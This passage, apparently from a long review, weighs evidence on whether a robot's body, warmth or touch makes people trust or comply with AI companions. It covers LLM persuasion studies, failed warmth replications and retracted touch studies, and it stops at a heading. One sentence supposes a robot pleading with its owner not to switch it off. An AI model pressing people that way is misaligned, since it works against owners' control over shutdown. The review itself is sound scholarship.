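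Esterwood and colleagues also estimate that between 64 and 79 per cent of the variation in the studies' results reflects something other than sampling error. The kind of comparison may explain some of this. For social presence, the average effect was −0.25 against screens and almost exactly zero against virtual reality. That would make sense if the effect depends on the feeling of sharing a space with the robot, which a headset can also provide. But both intervals include zero, and the one for virtual reality runs from −0.45 to 0.45.

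None of these outcomes is persuasion. People take advice from a satnav, for instance, without thinking of it as a social being. Esterwood and colleagues treat the outcomes as drivers of trust and acceptance, but their effect could be weak, and the link would need its own evidence.

According to Esterwood and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2023) found that physical robots had an advantage on objective measures, such as what people do or how well they perform, but not on subjective ones, such as ratings. If people respond to a body without reflecting on it, as the amplification view holds, questionnaires could miss an effect that appears in behaviour. Esterwood and colleagues say that their own results contradict the 2023 finding, because they saw no difference on objective measures of engagement. But they had only five studies of that kind, and the interval,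 from −0.61 to 0.26, is wide enough that Roesler and colleagues could still be right.

The most precise estimate is for acceptance, a broad category that includes trust, enjoyment, anxiety and the intention to use a robot. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* combined 30 studies with 1,944 participants and found an overall effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The average difference in either direction is therefore unlikely to be much above 0.16, or a d of about 0.3. The separate result for trust was also non-significant. These results count against the strong form of the amplification view, in which a robot's mere presence in the room makes people substantially more trusting. They are weaker evidence about a robot that people live with for a year, and an average over many kinds of robot could hide a few that inspire a lot of trust.

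Studies that measure behaviour favour physical embodiment more than studies that use ratings, but they are fewer and mostly smaller. A modest effect on compliance seems more likely than none, but the last of these meta-analyses makes a large, general effect on trust or acceptance seem unlikely.

### How much words do alone

If an AI can change people's minds through text, a body may add little. There is much more evidence on text than on robots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, mostly in the United States. Each study compared messages or conversations from a language model with those from people. The topics included vaccination, propaganda and policy, and in one study the persuader tried to influence quiz answers.

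In the version published in *Scientific Reports*, Hölbling and colleagues conclude that language models and humans are about equally persuasive, with a negligible average difference of g = 0.02. This figure compares the models with human persuaders, so it doesn't mean that the models had no effect. Participants came from online panels, so the human persuaders also lacked a bodily presence, and the analysis shows that models match humans when both have only words.

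Nearly half of the participants behind the average came from two experiments in a single paper on political persuasion. Results varied widely between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues suggest that the model, the topic and the format of the conversation together explain most of the variation. With only 12 effect sizes, that explanation is tentative. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all well behind those of late 2026. Only one of the 12 comparisons, the quiz, measured behaviour. In it, 708 people took part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed.

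*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent experiments on conversation, which are also the largest. The three experiments covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model's persuasive power depended most on how developers trained it after its initial training and how they instructed it. The extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. None of the models had a face or a body. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, discusses this work together with a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, who tested conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In both projects, people's positions moved in the direction the AI argued for.

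It is easier to change people's opinions than how much money they give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to a language model, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. The model shared more facts than the human advisers and justified its recommendations more often, and people preferred its advice. Yet final donations did not differ between the three groups. When advisers suggested an amount, the model's suggestions averaged about £37 and the humans' about £36. If people would have given roughly that much anyway, the advice had little room to change their donations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a well-liked adviser is influential, whether or not it has a body.

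Hölbling and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model, which distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as how credible or attractive the source seems, and they are more likely to do this when they are tired, distracted or not very interested. A language model is well suited to the central route because it can produce a relevant argument for almost anything. A robot's body adds no arguments, so it would have to work mostly through the peripheral route. Its effect should therefore be small in a careful discussion of tax policy and larger when a tired owner is deciding whether to renew a subscription.

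A second theory leads to a similar prediction. People often become more critical once they recognise someone is trying to persuade them. For example, followers may discount an influencer's recommendation when they know a company paid for it. A robot that looks like a baby animal doesn't resemble a salesperson, so it might not put people on their guard. Both predictions are plausible, but the large experiments on language models can't test them because they all took place on screens.

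### Robots that run on language models

Several teams have now put a language model inside a robot. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of the body. In the experiment, sixty people read a story about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, then talked about her with either Pepper, a humanoid robot with a hard plastic body, or a chatbot that spoke through a laptop. Both used the same language model, GPT-4o, and both asked the person to help with a fundraiser by stuffing envelopes. The robot and the chatbot were each told to sound empathetic in half of their conversations and neutral in the rest.

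People offered an average of 3.4 hours to the empathetic robot, 4.0 to the neutral robot, 4.6 to the empathetic chatbot and 3.0 to the neutral chatbot. The differences were not significant. People also did not rate the robot as more likeable or more trustworthy than the laptop.

Darwesh and colleagues reported the main test incorrectly, since its degrees of freedom (which depend on the number of participants) don't fit a sample of 60. Recalculating the test from the averages and standard deviations gives F = 0.96, below the value of about 2.8 needed for significance, so the conclusion stands. Combining the groups by body gives 3.7 hours for the robot and 3.8 for the chatbot. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from about 1.5 hours in the chatbot's favour to 1.3 hours in the robot's. In terms of d, effects of around 0.5 in either direction remain possible.

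The two conditions differed in more than the body. The chatbot displayed its words on the monitor as well as speaking them, and people pressed a button to talk to it, whereas with Pepper they had to wait for a beep. The study measured promises to volunteer, not actual volunteering. The plea was also for another person, Katie Banks, rather than for the machine itself. Darwesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which people felt more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one, so a body might matter more when a machine pleads for itself, for instance by asking its owner not to switch it off.

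*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o in both conditions. Six people solved a small crossword with help from Botson, a little 3D-printed robot that waves and dances, and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT. They rated the voice more helpful, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the robot. On average, they were exactly neutral about which they trusted more to give correct answers. Half found the robot more fun.

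Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the comparison put the robot at a disadvantage because it had a mechanical voice, needed a button press and had to keep its replies to about 30 words. Still, the result shows how a touchable companion might fail in practice. Owners who can talk fluently to their phone may have little patience with a slow or stilted robot, however charming it is. But Abu-raddaha and colleagues mention an experiment that favored a robot, in which people playing rock-paper-scissors were less suspicious of cheating by Pepper than by an AI without a body.

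Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) also used Pepper as the persuader in a pilot study, *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*. Twelve participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 lessons among school subjects, and 400 grams of food among the ingredients of a meal. After each choice the robot, running GPT-4 Turbo, argued for whichever option had received the least, and participants could then question it and revise their decision. They responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments that took more account of their own situation. The study had no screen or voice-only condition, so it can't show whether Pepper's body contributed. Vonschallen and colleagues cite another experiment in which robots with language models engaged people more than text or voice agents did. But they point out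 that engagement is not persuasion, and that earlier research on such robots had not looked at whether people change their decisions to comply.

These experiments all used models from 2023 or 2024, and the robots were slow. Pepper paused for about three seconds before replying to Vonschallen's participants and couldn't listen while speaking. A fluent robot may be more persuasive than these were, but a fluent phone app will be too, and it isn't obvious which gains more.

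*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the robot the same and varied how it talked. The responsive version offered encouragement in 36 per cent of its turns, used words like "we" and "let's" in 42 per cent, and acknowledged people's feelings in 13 per cent. The comparison version did almost none of this. People's trust scores were about 26 points higher for the responsive version on one 100-point scale and about 15 points higher on another, although they performed no better on the task. This is what the sceptical view predicts, because the body was the same and trust still differed considerably. However, the experiment didn't test whether the same warm words would have worked as well from a loudspeaker.

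### The experiment that would separate the body from the words

Neither Darwesh's comparison nor Botson's isolates the body, because each also changes the voice, the display or the way of taking turns. A better experiment would use the same language model, instructions, voice and response time throughout. Volunteers would all come to the same room and be randomly assigned to speak to a loudspeaker, a live video of a robot, or the robot itself. Comparing the robot with the loudspeaker would measure the effect of the whole body, and comparing it with the video would measure the effect of physical presence. Further conditions could test softness, heat and touch.

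If a model's instructions say that it has a body, it may talk about that body, and its words will then differ from those of the version on a screen. Vonschallen and colleagues varied this separately: some of their robots wore a jacket and glasses, and only some of those had instructions that mentioned the outfit. To isolate the effect of the body, researchers should not tell the model which condition it is in, and they should compare the transcripts afterwards. The words will still differ somewhat, because people may speak differently to a robot and the model will respond to what they say. Researchers could measure that indirect effect by playing fixed recordings of the same arguments to another group of volunteers.

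Vonschallen's charity task would be a good basis for the outcome measure, since it records how much money people move to the option they liked least. The money should be real, because advice had little effect on real donations. Some of the robot's requests should go against the volunteer's interests, to distinguish the amplification view from the benefit view. The researchers should measure attitudes as well as compliance.

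The sample would have to be far larger than is usual in robotics. If the true effect is as small as the average for acceptance (an r of 0.07, or a d of about 0.14), researchers would need about 800 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Adjusting for each person's initial choice could roughly halve that number if initial and final choices are closely related. Vonschallen's sessions lasted about an hour, so 800 of them would take 100 eight-hour days with one robot. Text experiments recruit tens of thousands of people online at little cost, which largely explains why researchers know so much more about the persuasive power of text than about the effect of a physical body.

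A laboratory version would still leave out the relationship that develops between a user and a companion over time. Autom's users had weeks to get used to their robot, and owners of touchable companions may have years. Testing the effect of that relationship would require a home trial lasting months, in which a robot and an app had the same voice and memory. If the app's users agreed to requests as often as the robot's users, within a margin fixed in advance, that would support the sceptical view.

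## Whether physical warmth makes people more trusting

Pepper, Nao and Autom have hard, unheated bodies, so experiments with them can't test the effect of heat. The idea that heat matters comes largely from two short experiments, neither involving a machine, that the psychologists Lawrence Williams and John Bargh published in *Science* in 2008.

In the coffee experiment, 41 volunteers each briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee for an experimenter, who gave a plausible reason for asking. They then read a short description of an intelligent, skilful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious person, and rated that person on ten traits, five of which concerned interpersonal warmth. Those who had held hot coffee judged the person to be more generous and caring than those who had held iced coffee did.

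In the heat-pack experiment, 53 people held a hot or cold therapeutic pack, thinking they were evaluating it as a product. They then chose a bottled drink or an ice cream as a reward. Williams and Bargh presented one as a treat for the participant and the other as a gift for a friend, and varied which was which. Of the people who had held a cold pack, 75 per cent chose the treat for themselves, compared with 46 per cent of those who had held a hot one.

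Bargh later argued that the brain is wired to connect physical and interpersonal warmth, so that heat biases people's judgement of others before they notice. If he is right, a heated robot has an advantage over any app, and its owner is unlikely to guard against the effect. But neither experiment measured trust. The coffee volunteers rated a stranger on paper and never had to rely on that stranger. They also weren't judging the thing that had warmed them, as the owner of a heated robot would be.

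### Why the results looked fragile

Chabris, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, put the original effects at r = 0.28 for the coffee and r = 0.31 for the heat packs. Those are large effects for such a slight intervention, and they came from very small samples. Both results were also of borderline significance. The coffee experiment's test statistic was F = 4.08, just short of the usual cut-off of 4.09 for a study of that size.

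A result that just reaches the threshold for statistical significance may well fail to replicate, even when the effect is real. If the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed, an identical study has about an even chance of reaching significance. Two such studies would both reach it about one time in four.

The heat-pack result depended on very few people. The published percentages correspond to 18 of 24 people taking the reward for themselves after the cold pack and 12 of 26 after the hot one. Researchers often summarise such a difference with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference:

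$$\text{OR} = \frac{18/6}{12/14} = 3.5$$

If one more person with a hot pack had kept the reward instead of giving it away, the difference would not have been significant. Almost all of the difference also came from one version of the form, in which the ice cream was the treat for oneself. On that version, 13 of 14 people with cold packs kept the treat, compared with 6 of 12 with hot packs. When the drink was the treat for oneself, 5 of 10 people with cold packs kept it, compared with 6 of 14 with hot packs. The theory doesn't explain why warmth would make people more generous with ice cream but not with drinks.

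### Larger studies that found nothing

Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014), in *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"*, repeated the heat-pack experiment at two American universities and one British one. They preregistered the study and aimed for 300 people per site, enough to give each site a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. In the 2008 experiment, the researcher dealt with participants directly as they received their packs and might have revealed how they were expected to respond. Lynott and colleagues ruled this out by seating people behind a partition with two closed boxes and a booklet of instructions on which box to open.

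In all, 861 people took part. The table leaves out 48 of them, mostly under exclusion rules that the researchers had agreed in advance.

| Study | People analysed | Chose for themselves after a cold pack | Chose for themselves after a hot pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Bargh (2008) | 50 | 75% | 46% |
| Kenyon College | 294 | 40% | 51% |
| Michigan State University | 237 | 52% | 53% |
| University of Manchester | 282 | 61% | 67% |

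At all three sites, the people with hot packs were slightly more selfish. The difference at Kenyon was statistically significant (p = .045), but it is far more likely to be due to chance than to a real effect of warmth. The original results also had p-values just under .05, so they have the same problem. Across the three sites, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02). The original study's interval was 1.06 to 11.73, so the two don't overlap.

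A printing error at the Manchester site made fruit juice the selfish choice for everyone with a hot pack and a smoothie the selfish choice for everyone with a cold one, so a general preference for one drink could have hidden an effect of temperature. The other two sites didn't have this problem, and they found no benefit from warmth either.

Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments outside the laboratory under double-blind conditions, with 128 people for the coffee and 177 for the heat packs. The effects were r = −0.03 and r = 0.02. Samples of that size give 95 per cent intervals of about −0.20 to 0.14 and −0.13 to 0.17, which exclude effects as large as the original ones but not small ones. A Bayesian analysis also found substantially more support for no effect than for the original hypothesis.

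FORRT's *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists these two papers as failed replications. The original paper has nonetheless remained influential. It had 2,033 citations by 2024, according to *Physical and social warmth*, and its yearly citation rate had stayed steady through 2022.

### Replies to the replications

One defence of the original finding is that many students have heard of the coffee experiment, and someone who suspects that the cup is meant to influence them may correct for its effect. Lynott and colleagues excluded participants who mentioned a connection between physical and interpersonal warmth, and including them made no difference to the results. However, some participants could have known about the link without mentioning it.

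Haavard Koppang and colleagues tested this defence in *Physical and social warmth*. They asked 127 students in San Diego and Oslo to carry either hot tea or iced water for about four minutes on the way to the laboratory. There, about half of the students read the summary of Williams and Bargh's paper, and the others read one about consumerism. Everyone then rated the same imaginary person as in 2008. If awareness had been hiding the effect, the hot cup should have affected the ratings of the students who read about consumerism, but it made no difference in that group (F = 0.03, p = .87).

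With 65 students in the unaware group, the test's chance of detecting an effect as large as the original was a little under the usual target of 80 per cent, and Koppang and colleagues call their results inconclusive. In San Diego, students who held hot tea rated the person as somewhat warmer, while in Oslo they rated the person as slightly less warm. With about 30 students holding each type of cup in each city, random noise is a simpler explanation than culture for the difference between the cities.

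The awareness defence would also weaken the case for worrying about heated robots, because if reading one paragraph is enough to cancel the effect, a notice on the box could protect the buyer.

Another defence is that heat affects some people more than others. A person with a warm temperament, for example, might be more sensitive to signs of warmth. Koppang and colleagues checked this by giving their students a personality questionnaire, and found that neither warm nor cold traits changed the effect of the cup. Their study doesn't support the idea, but the idea remains possible because a sample of this size could easily miss such an interaction.

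Koppang and colleagues also suggest that the surroundings could matter, because a hot cup may be pleasant for someone who is cold and unpleasant for someone who is already too warm. This fits the theory of social thermoregulation. Lynott and colleagues tested part of their Kenyon sample on an unusually cool June evening and part on a much warmer July evening, and found a similar pattern on both. In Manchester, it made no difference whether people were indoors or outdoors. These were exploratory comparisons of small groups, so they could have missed a modest effect of the weather.

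Perhaps the most important objection for robots is that Williams and Bargh compared hot coffee with iced coffee. Even if their results had held up, the iced coffee might have made people harsher while the hot coffee did nothing. An unheated robot in a living room is at room temperature, so to justify a heater, a designer needs evidence that a surface at skin temperature does better than that.

### What is left of the link

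Some evidence that warmth and closeness go together has held up, but most of it is correlational, including the week-long study and the diary study described earlier. Participants in the diary study rated themselves as more agreeable on days when they felt physically warmer. This was true regardless of the outdoor temperature, which suggests that feeling warm mattered more than the weather. However, a good mood could make people rate themselves as both warmer and more agreeable.

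Koppang and colleagues describe a brain imaging study that adds a little evidence. In it, a brain region called the insula became active both when people held something warm and when they exchanged messages with their families. But the insula takes part in many other processes, so this overlap doesn't show that warming someone's hand will change their opinion of a stranger.

Other findings in this line of research have also been hard to replicate. Bargh and a colleague reported in 2012 that lonelier people took more warm baths and showers, as though replacing social warmth with physical warmth. Another team tried nine times, with larger samples, and did not find this link. Lynott and colleagues point out that the best-known finding about heat and behaviour is that higher temperatures tend to go with more aggression, not more kindness.

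None of this refutes the biological part of social thermoregulation. But the case for a heated robot depends on the claim that a few minutes of contact with something warm makes people judge someone else more favourably. That claim has failed in every large test. Koppang and colleagues conclude that such an effect, if it exists, is "not easy to exploit for practical purposes".

### Comfort

Unlike a coffee cup, a warm robot is both the warm object and the social partner, so an effect that was not found with cups could still appear in experiments with robots. There are three separate claims about warm robots: that the warmth is pleasant, that it makes people like or trust the robot more, and that it makes people do what the robot says.

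The best-known work on warm robots concerns HuggieBot, a robot built to hug people. In *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, Block and Kuchenbecker (2018) had thirty people hug a PR2, a bulky research robot with a hard metal exterior. Each person hugged it in three conditions, in random order. In one, the robot had no padding. In another, it wore foam, cotton and fluffy purple fabric. The third looked the same as the second but had an electric blanket, a heating pad and chemical hand warmers under the fabric. After each hug, people rated how safe, social and caring the robot seemed, and how happy and comforted they felt.

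People felt significantly more comforted by the padded, heated robot than by the bare one (p = .049), but those robots differed in both padding and heat. The two padded robots differed only in heat, and their scores did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings. Block and Kuchenbecker nonetheless conclude that people prefer hugging a warm robot to a cold one. The participants' comments give this some support, since seven of the 30 named the warmth when asked what they had enjoyed. But they commented at the end of the session, after each had exchanged at least ten hugs with the heated robot and only one with the padded, unheated one.

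Participants also said they trusted the robot more at the end of the experiment than at the start. This increase can't be attributed to heat either, because everyone hugged every version of the robot. Their trust may have grown because they found that a large metal robot could hug them without hurting them.

More recent work suggests that only a narrow range of temperatures feels right. *Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch* (2025) describes a test of Paro, the robot seal, with added heat and vibration. People did not always need warmth to feel comfortable, but they took its absence to mean that the robot lacked life or social presence. At the warm setting, 11 participants called the temperature comfortable but borderline too hot. They also expected the heat to be spread as it would be in a living body, so a single hot spot could make the robot seem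 less lifelike.

Heat without a robot can have the opposite effect. In *A Controlled Study on Evaluation of Thermal Stimulation Influence on Affective Measures*, researchers warmed or cooled people's upper backs and asked for their emotional responses to pictures. The responses were less positive at 36 °C than at a neutral temperature, and for some kinds of picture they were also more intense. A second measure of emotion showed no difference. DroidUp advertises a skin temperature range for its humanoid that goes up to 36 °C. Warming someone's back is different from giving them a warm hug, but the result is a reason not to assume that more heat is always more comforting.

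Warmth can therefore make a robot more pleasant and lifelike for some people, at the right temperature and in the right places. The evidence for softness is better. In the HuggieBot experiment, padding alone made the robot seem safer, though the effect was barely statistically significant.

### Liking and trust

The most direct evidence that a warm robot inspires trust comes from Nie and colleagues' *Can you hold my hand?* (2012). They randomly assigned 39 people to watch a horror film clip while holding a robot's warm hand, its cold hand, or no hand. They report that warmth and handholding increased people's feelings of friendship and trust towards the robot. They also warn of negative effects when a machine offers something like a human touch but looks mechanical. Block and Kuchenbecker say that participants did react negatively to the robot, which they describe as a very mechanical-looking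 RoboSapien.

The film was a good choice because frightened people have a reason to want a hand to hold. But the study split only 39 people into three groups, or about 13 per group. A comparison of two groups that small has less than a one in four chance of detecting a medium effect, and can reach significance only if the observed d is at least 0.8. The original coffee experiment also had too few participants, and the groups here were even smaller.

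Park and Lee (2013), in *I am a warm robot*, tested a robot dinosaur with warm, intermediate or cool skin, along with a group that did not interact with it physically. According to Block and Kuchenbecker, people saw the robot as more sociable when it was warmer. The intermediate temperature lets researchers test whether warmth helps or cold does harm. But people may enjoy a robot's company without trusting its advice, so the sociability finding does not show that warmth increases trust.

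Two experiments published in 2018 come closer to isolating the effect of heat. Both used Nakama, a motorised teddy bear with a heating pad in its belly, which people used to send each other messages. In the first experiment, 65 people held the bear for about 30 seconds while it stroked their arm, supposedly at a stranger's command. For about a third of them, the bear was at room temperature. For the rest, it warmed the skin to between 30 and 36 °C, and the researchers told half of this group that they were feeling the stranger's body heat. The bear was equally soft for everyone, so this is a cleaner test of heat than comparing a bare robot with a padded, heated one.

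The second experiment tested heat under conditions more likely to show an effect. Thirty-one couples watched scary films in separate rooms, and each person held the bear during one film while it delivered what they believed were comforting gestures from their partner. Judging by their ratings and how much their palms sweated, the film upset them, and heat did not calm them. In both experiments, heat had no significant effect on how close people felt to the other person, how warm they judged that person's character to be, or how comforted they felt. People who felt insecure in relationships did not respond differently.

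The researchers combined the two experiments, in which 39 people held an unheated bear and 81 held a heated one. This sample gave them roughly a 70 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect, so heat is unlikely to have had a large one. Most of the averages slightly favoured warmth, and the researchers estimated that confirming such small differences would take between 123 and 1,188 people, depending on the measure. But people used the bear only to communicate with another person, so these experiments can't rule out that heat would make people fonder of a robot with its own personality. They also don't test the theory about C-tactile fibres, because the heat was in the bear's belly, not the paw that did the stroking.

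However, people who believed they were feeling their partner's body heat thought the bear offered more scope for expressing emotion than people who thought the heat was just a setting. The temperature was the same, so the difference came from what the heat meant to each group. This favours the idea that the effect of touch depends on how people interpret it.

The robot's behaviour also mattered more than its temperature in the HuggieBot experiment. People first hugged the robot three times, with its padding and heat varied. Block and Kuchenbecker then had them hug the heated version nine more times, varying how tightly and how long it held on. Adding foam or heat had not made the robot seem more caring, but it seemed significantly less caring when it let go too soon. This supports the sceptical claim that conduct counts for more than physical form, although this conduct depends on the robot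 having arms.

Robot designers, meanwhile, have come to treat the value of warmth as settled. Block and Kuchenbecker got the idea of heating their robot partly from the coffee experiment. They knew that Lynott and colleagues had failed to replicate the heat-pack result, but wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had had trouble replicating the coffee result. Chabris and colleagues reported such trouble at around the same time. Block, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *The Six Hug Commandments*, then made "be warm" one of six rules for hugging robots, on the grounds that the 2018 experiment had already validated it. Their own experiment, in which 32 people hugged a new robot, varied how the robot noticed people, fitted its arms around them and released them, but not how warm it was. In 2025 a review of soft robots, *Soft is Safe*, stated that a robot's warmth had induced trust and friendship.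 The later claims rely on citations of earlier work, with no new test of temperature.

Better evidence may come from the University of Milan, where PIS describes an experiment in which 28 young adults hold the hands of a Nao robot. The robot's hands are warmer than, cooler than or the same temperature as a human hand. An infrared camera records changes in the participants' skin temperature as a sign of stress, and questionnaires cover comfort and trust. The human-temperature condition should help to show whether people want warmth itself or only a hand at the temperature they expect. If every participant tries all three temperatures, the study would have a reasonable chance of detecting a medium effect, but not a small one. Two members of the group, Cappelletto and Galimberti, have already drawn on a Nao experiment for a philosophical argument. *What Effect Does Your Nonhuman Touch Have on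 Me?* (2026) argues that researchers should pay more attention to what robots are made of, particularly their heat, and rely less on theories centred on thought.

### Doing what a warm robot says

None of these experiments tested whether people obey the warm machines. Nobody asked the participants who held a warm robotic hand to follow its advice, give it money or tell it a secret. An experiment with a hugging robot did measure donations, but it varied whether the robot hugged back, not how warm it was.

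The closest evidence comes from studies in which people held heat packs and could choose a gift for a friend, a real choice that required a small sacrifice. Lynott et al. and Chabris et al. tested hundreds of people and found that warmth did not make them more likely to choose the gift. But nobody had asked these people to be generous. Heat might still make someone more willing to grant a request from a warm AI companion in their arms, even if it doesn't make them kinder.

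A more direct study of trust, by a team that included Williams and Bargh, reported in 2011 that people who had touched something cold invested less money with an anonymous partner. That result suggests cold reduces trust, so it gives companies a reason to avoid robots that feel cold rather than a reason to make warm ones. It also comes from the same line of research as the experiments that failed to replicate.

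A proper test would be easy to set up, because a heater can change a robot's temperature without changing its words, voice or movements. Researchers could randomly assign people to hold the same talking robot at room temperature or at skin temperature, then have it make a request they have reason to refuse. The person running the session would not need to know whether the heater was on. If half of the people agreed without heat, the study would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent with heat. That is about 30 times the size of the group that held the robot's warm hand during the horror film.

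## Whether a human touch makes people comply

Most experiments on touch recorded what people did, such as how much they tipped or whether they agreed to a request, which is an advantage over research on heat. The touching was between people, so the results can't show what a robot's touch would achieve. But the idea that a robot's touch might persuade comes largely from this research, so if the human effect is small or doubtful, there is less reason to expect one from a robot.

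The Midas touch effect is the reported tendency of people to comply, help or tip more after a brief touch. Named after the king who turned whatever he touched to gold, it comes from a restaurant experiment that April Crusco and Christopher Wetzel published in 1984. Waitresses returning change touched some customers on the palm, some on the shoulder and others not at all. Changing Minds' *Touch them* gives the average tips as 12 per cent of the bill without a touch, 14 per cent with a touch on the shoulder and 17 per cent with a touch on the palm. The difference between palm and shoulder was not significant, and the effect didn't depend on the customer's sex or the type of restaurant.

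Nobody asked these customers for anything, and most would have tipped anyway. The touch changed how much they tipped, which is quite different from making them do something they would otherwise refuse. C-tactile fibres also seem unlikely to be responsible, because the palm has few of them, if any, and they respond best to slow strokes rather than a fleeting touch. If the effect is real, it probably depends more on what the customer takes the touch to mean.

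### What people did after a touch

In most of the other field experiments, an assistant approaches strangers, touches some of them on the arm for a second or two, and makes the same request of everyone.

Chris Kleinke reported in 1977 that people were more likely to return coins they had found in a phone booth, or to give some to a stranger, if the person asking touched their forearm. Jacob Hornik, once with Shmuel Ellis, and Paulsell and Goldman found that touch also made people more willing to take part in surveys, which take a little more effort. In *Increasing compliance with a request* (2008), a woman asked 360 bystanders to fill in a questionnaire. More agreed if she touched them, and more still if she touched them twice. Nannberg and Hansen touched people who had already agreed to fill in a long questionnaire about highly personal subjects, and found that they kept at it for longer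 than people who weren't touched. This is perhaps the closest this research has come to testing requests for the private details an AI companion might ask for.

Touch also seemed to make customers spend more. Stephen and Zweigenhaft, Hornik, Lynn and colleagues, and Ebesu Hubbard and colleagues all found that it raised tips. Smith, Gier and Willis found that it helped sell products, and Hornik found that shoppers who were touched stayed in the store longer and bought more.

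Fewer studies have tested demanding requests. In one, strangers who had been touched were more willing to mind a "large and very excited" dog while its owner went into a shop. In another, patients took more of their antibiotics if the doctor had touched them while asking them to promise to take the tablets. *Tactile Contact as a Marketing Tool* describes a health education programme for crack cocaine users in which touch was associated with a higher rate of return for a second visit. The result was statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge low power and wide confidence intervals.

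Blood donation is the exception. In *Failure of Tactile Contact to Increase Request Compliance*, Guéguen, Afifi and colleagues (2011) asked 281 engineering students to give blood that day. Of the students touched on the forearm, 45 per cent agreed and 11 per cent turned up, compared with 48 per cent and 11 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of touch on agreement runs from a decrease of about 14 percentage points to an increase of 9. The researchers suggest that a light touch is enough to win a small favour but not one that people find frightening.

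A 1993 meta-analysis by Chris Segrin covered 13 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.21, equivalent to roughly 60 per cent of people agreeing when touched, against 40 per cent when not.

### The Guéguen retractions

Nicolas Guéguen, a marketing researcher at the Université de Bretagne-Sud in France, co-authored the blood study and the studies with the dog and the antibiotics. On 25 February 2025, the journal *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five of his papers, two of them on touch and compliance. One, from 2002, concerned a request to take part in a street survey. The other was written with Robert-Vincent Joule. *Touch, compliance, and awareness of tactile contact* (2007) describes a woman asking 368 female smokers for a cigarette. More of them supposedly gave her one if she touched their forearm.

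According to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted*, the journal's editors based the retractions on implausible methods, a lack of ethics approval and informed consent, data that were implausible or incorrectly analysed, and "antiquated reference lists". By then, other papers had cited the two touch papers 80 times. Five of those citations came after March 2023, when the journal published a formal warning about the papers (reproduced in Improbable Research's *Guéguen Busted?*, 2023).

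The editors drew on work by two critics, Nick Brown and James Heathers, who had sent the French Psychological Society a long analysis of ten of Guéguen's papers in 2015. After two years without a satisfactory answer, Brown and Heathers (2017) published their criticisms on Brown's blog, *steamtraen*. They found that the papers reported very large effects from trivial causes and contained many statistical errors and some mathematically impossible results. In one study, all 500 young women whom researchers stopped in the street agreed to give their age, and all were between 18 and 25. Another study supposedly used 99 assistants to breathalyse 1,965 people leaving bars. Brown and Heathers estimated that the equipment cost around €1,500, but the paper mentions no funding. They asked for the name of a single assistant, or any field notes or emails, and received none. Guéguen instead sent the society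 25 unrelated reports by undergraduates.

Some of this has innocent explanations. A French researcher commented under the post that France did not require ethics approval for non-medical studies, and that hundreds of Guéguen's students probably did fieldwork as coursework, which would make them hard to trace. Brown replied that a study as large as the breathalyser one would still have left emails behind.

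Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, according to Retraction Watch, but it also found serious problems with one of his studies. Brown's later post on *steamtraen* (2020) describes two proceedings. In the first, university officials examined Guéguen's research and he agreed to retract two papers. When he didn't, the university asked a journal to withdraw one of them, a study of high heels. The *Retraction Note to Arch Sex Behav (2015) 44:2227–2235* states that the university's investigation had found "serious methodological weaknesses and statistical errors" and that the data were unreliable. The second was a disciplinary inquiry, which the university passed to a panel in Angers. Two people with inside knowledge told Brown that the panel had found no breach of scientific integrity. That finding does not establish that Guéguen's data are reliable, which is what matters for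 judging whether touch makes people comply.

Darnon and Klein (2019), who edited another journal, the *International Review of Social Psychology*, asked the psychologist Hans IJzerman to examine six of Guéguen's papers on other topics. He found errors in all six and recommended retracting two. The editors retracted none, partly because research standards had changed since the papers came out. A third touch paper, on courtship, has been under a formal warning since 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024).

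Writers on touching machines have relied only partly on this work. *Implementing social and affective touch to enhance user experience in human-robot interaction* presents the Midas touch effect as established, but its examples of tipping, lending money and shopping do not come from the five retracted papers. *The Meaning of the Virtual Midas Touch* (Spapé, Hoggan and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which Guéguen and a colleague reported that touching a bus driver could get a passenger a free ride, but that study is not among the five either. A popular article in Behavioral Scientist, *Tips, Clicks, and Charitable Gifts*, has the clearest link to a retracted paper. It extends the argument to care robots and mentions a 2007 French study of people giving away cigarettes, which matches Guéguen and Joule's retracted study.

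### What remains without his papers

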